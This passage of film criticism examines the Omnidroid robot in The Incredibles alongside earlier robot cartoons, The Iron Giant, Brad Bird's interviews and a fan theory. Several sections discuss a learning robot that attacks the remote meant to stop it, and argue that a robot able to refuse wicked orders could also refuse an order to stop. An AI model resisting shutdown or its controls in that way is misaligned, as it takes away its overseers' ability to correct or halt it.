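The robot is harder to blame. Blame would make sense if it could understand that hurting people is wrong and act on that understanding. The film shows that it can trace a signal and choose a target, but those abilities fall far short of a conscience.

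Brad Bird also puts some of the blame on Mr. Incredible. In a January 2005 interview at the Museum of the Moving Image, he complained that nobody points out that "Bob screws up, too". Bird said that when Buddy turned up in his home-made rocket boots, Mr. Incredible could have told him that he worked alone but that the boots were very inventive, and encouraged him to keep going. In that case, "a lot of the bad stuff wouldn't have happened".

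He may well be right about the cause. But a hero's snub doesn't make anyone a murderer, and Bird calls it only a mistake. Mr. Incredible also contributed in a way he couldn't have known about, because his win on the island prompted Syndrome to build a stronger robot.

### If Syndrome had meant well

Syndrome is such an obvious villain that it is hard to tell how much of the disaster comes from the machine. A different inventor might want a robot to defend Metroville. She trains it in safe matches against volunteers, keeps the versions that win, and wears a remote so that she can stop it. This version of the story has no murders or staged attack, but the robot's likely reason for attacking the remote remains, because it has a history of winning fights and the remote makes it lose. If she presses the button in the middle of a fight, her robot may treat her as Syndrome's treated him.

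An honest inventor's good intentions wouldn't change what the robot had learned to do, but she would have a better chance of containing it. Syndrome needed secrecy because the crowd had to believe he had won by his own strength, so he couldn't give the police a second remote or tell the army where the robot was weak. An honest inventor could do both, and could also ask other engineers to look for flaws before the robot went near a city.

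Cartoons told stories about harmless inventors and dangerous robots seventy years before *The Incredibles*. *Animation's Greatest Robot Revolts Through History* (Alexander, 2026), a survey for the animation news site Cartoon Brew, connects these cartoons to technocracy, the idea of a society where scientists govern and machines do all the work. Technocracy was a popular topic during the Great Depression, and nearly every Hollywood cartoon studio responded with a short in which the hero invents a robot to do his chores. The robot usually goes haywire and tries to kill him.

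Alexander considers Ub Iwerks' *Techno-Cracked* (1933) one of the best. Flip the Frog's lawn-mowing robot goes on a mowing spree and turns on him when he tries to stop it. Syndrome's robot also attacks him when he interferes with what it is doing, although Flip only wanted to get out of a chore.

Alexander's other examples from the decade are *The Iron Man* (1930), which he believes has the first humanoid robot in a cartoon, and Disney's *Modern Inventions* (1937), in which Donald Duck visits a museum full of obstinate machines.

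In more recent cartoons, the robot often does harm by taking a decent instruction too far. The Professor in *The Powerpuff Girls* builds a giant robot to fight the girls' battles so they won't get hurt, and it destroys their town while trying to save the day. The Safety Bots in *Codename: Kids Next Door* take the job of protecting children so far that they try to wipe the children out. The Omnidroid, by contrast, had a harmful instruction from the start, and the only part of Syndrome's plan it clearly rejects is its own defeat.

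Alexander includes the Omnidroid in his survey, describing it as a learning robot that "figures out how to bypass its controls". That slightly overstates what the robot does. It gets the controls away from Syndrome, but they still work when the family presses the buttons. The survey also can't show how common such stories are, because Alexander was looking for robot revolts. He mentions friendly cartoon robots, such as Wall-E, only in passing.

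The picture at the top of his article combines *The Incredibles* and *Toy Story 5* with *The Mechanical Monsters* (1941), a Superman cartoon from the Fleischer studio about an inventor who sends out robots to steal for him. The robots obey him, so the cartoon is only about misuse, while *Techno-Cracked* is only about lost control. Syndrome's robot goes from being misused to being out of control in a single afternoon. Bird may have had the Fleischer cartoons in mind. He told the Museum of the Moving Image audience that he loved them and thought they were the last animated superhero films with full production values, though he didn't mention this one by name.

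Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, offer a broader way to classify the robot. For *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
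| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people no longer needing each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: machines turning against people |

In their account, control connects each hope to its fear. The Depression cartoons begin with the hope of ease, since their heroes want robots to do the chores, and end in uprising. The Omnidroid belongs in the last row throughout the film. Syndrome's weapons give him power over other people until one of the weapons attacks him. Obsolescence also appears in his plan to sell inventions that would let anybody be a hero, which would leave the Supers with nothing special to offer.

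Cave and Dihal's scheme fits Syndrome's point of view better than his victims'. It treats dominance as a hope, which it was for Syndrome, but for the Supers on the island it was a threat, and the robots that killed them weren't rising up against anyone. The scheme also classifies what people imagine, which may have little to do with what the technology can do. Cave and Dihal argued that these ideas matter anyway because they can influence how people develop and regulate AI.

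### A weapon that chooses not to be one

A perfectly obedient Omnidroid would still have killed Supers for as long as Syndrome wanted. Preventing that kind of misuse requires someone to refuse to take part, and in Bird's previous film, *The Iron Giant* (1999), the robot itself refuses.

The film takes place in Maine in 1957, where a boy named Hogarth befriends an enormous robot from space. The giant is gentle, but its body contains weapons that come out automatically when it senses a threat, and it nearly kills Hogarth when he points a toy gun at it. Later, believing the army has killed Hogarth, it begins destroying the army's vehicles. Hogarth, who is still alive, tells the giant that it doesn't have to be a gun and can choose what to be, and it puts its weapons away. A frightened government agent then orders a nuclear strike that would wipe out the town. The giant flies up to meet the missile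 and takes the explosion itself.

Both robots are dangerous when someone attacks them. But the giant has a friend who teaches it that killing is wrong, while the Omnidroid is only known to learn from its opponents. The giant can also recognise its own mistakes and stop. If the Omnidroid had been able to do that, it might have refused to attack Metroville, and Syndrome would have had no use for his remote.

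That would be a good result with a maker like Syndrome, but a robot that can refuse a wicked order can also refuse a good one, including an order to stop. Nobody in *The Iron Giant* can switch the giant off. The town survives because a child happens to get through to the giant, minutes after it was firing on soldiers, and because the giant then makes a generous decision. An inventor who relied on this would need to be very sure of the robot's judgement.

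### What Bird has said about the film

Carl Goodman, who moderated the 2005 interview at the Museum of the Moving Image, described a theme of *The Iron Giant* as "this fitful relationship we have with the machines that we invent". The description suits the Omnidroid better, since no human invented the giant. Goodman was introducing a question about Pixar's computers, which Bird had described in a short documentary as an enemy the filmmakers had to defeat.

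Bird answered that the computer has a character of its own. He said it wants everything to be clean, smooth, weightless and plastic, and would be happiest making a feature about cubes spinning in a white void. His film needed things to be heavy, messy and large. He sometimes imagined the computer as HAL 9000, the machine in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts to avoid disconnection, politely advising him, "Don't make it big, Dave." The joke is about how hard it was to animate hair and cloth in the early 2000s, and isn't evidence of whether Bird thought real AI was dangerous.

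In another exchange, closer to the subject of the robot, Bird said that viewers on the left saw Syndrome as a figure like President George W. Bush who was "more about looking good than actually doing good". Goodman added that Syndrome "invents a nemesis in order to defeat it", and Bird replied, "Exactly." The audience laughed and applauded. Goodman's phrase summarizes the plot accurately, since Syndrome builds the enemy he plans to beat in public. Bird's agreement is weaker evidence that he meant the robot to stand for anything in politics, because he said almost immediately that he didn't want to plant his flag on either side.

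The film opened three days after Bush won re-election, and people on both sides claimed it as their own. Some viewers took its complaints about celebrating mediocrity as a sign that Bird admired Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed individual achievement. He said he had liked her for about six months when he was 22. A reporter writing for the New York Times opened an interview by suggesting that the film was pro-Bush. According to Bird, the reporter then called it a Bush film at the start of the article and a Kerry film at the end. Bird pointed out that he had come up with the idea long before Bush was president. He preferred not to spell out what he meant because he thought this would spoil the film, as explaining a joke spoils the joke.

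Bird said more about Syndrome as a person. Halfway through production, someone pointed out that he had modelled the villain on himself. He protested that he was a good guy, but came to accept the comparison and said that he related to every character in the film. Other people underestimate nearly all the main characters, including Syndrome. This sympathetic description of a mass murderer fits Bird's view that a kinder word to Buddy might have prevented everything that followed.

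More than twenty years later, Bird was still describing the film as a story about people. In an interview with Ashton (2026) about *Ray Gunn*, his new science-fiction detective film, he said he had thought *The Incredibles* was "just a goofy movie about a superhero family" and hadn't noticed how much of his own anxiety about work and fatherhood was in it. Asked whether new technology had made animation easier or harder, he said it made some fixes easier but was secondary to telling a story.

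In *Brad Bird Opens Up About the Decades-Long Journey to Make ‘Ray Gunn’*, Gaur (2026) asked Bird about characters who long to escape their circumstances, such as Mr. Incredible and Hogarth. Bird said that the longing never really goes away. He didn't discuss artificial intelligence or the Omnidroid in either interview.

Bird wants adults to take animation seriously. In 2005 he was delighted that critics were arguing about a mainstream animated feature at all. At a festival in Ottawa in September 2026, he still hoped to push the medium "less towards the kiddies table" (Lang, 2026, *Brad Bird And The ‘Ray Gunn’ Team Discuss Their Film At OIAF*). But neither ticket sales nor the opinions of adult critics can show what children learned about robots from *The Incredibles*.

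### The Pixar Theory

The most ambitious reading of the Omnidroid comes from a fan, Jon Negroni. *The Pixar Theory* (Negroni, 2013) fits all of Pixar's films into a single history in which humans, animals and machines struggle for power. The machines' part begins with the Omnidroid. After it fails to defeat the family, Negroni suggests, the machines give up on force and take over through Buy-n-Large, the corporation that runs the world in *WALL-E*, by meeting every human need until people can't manage without them. Pollution and a war with the animals follow, the surviving humans leave on a spaceship, and the machines have the planet to themselves, which is why there are no people in *Cars*.

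Negroni bases his case for the Omnidroid's role on several moments in *The Incredibles*. He accepts Mirage's cover story and Mr. Incredible's guess about why the robot rebelled. Because the robot later turns on Syndrome and attacks the city, he asks whether machines inherently hate humans. He also notes that several Supers died when machinery, such as a plane's turbine, caught their capes. He suggests that zero-point energy, which Syndrome mentions and which exists even in a vacuum, could explain how Pixar's toys come to life.

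The film doesn't support most of this. Mirage was lying, and the robot Mr. Incredible was guessing about was doing its job. The final Omnidroid attacks the city because Syndrome sent it there. The cape deaths look like accidents, as Negroni acknowledges. The Omnidroid does attack Syndrome, but one robot defending itself against a remote control is poor evidence of a plan by all machines. Negroni's only explanation of how a wrecked robot leads to a corporation that rules the world is that it is "reasonable to assume" the machines took over in some way that nobody expected.

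The theory also makes the machine a more important suspect than Syndrome. Negroni expects readers to name Syndrome as the main villain because he "basically commits genocide" against the Supers, but then asks, "Or does he?" He finds it odd that a rejected fan would go so far. As an account of the film, this excuses Syndrome for killings that he planned, recorded in his files and boasted about to Mr. Incredible. But Negroni tells readers not to take the theory too seriously, and writes that the point is to have fun and exercise the imagination.
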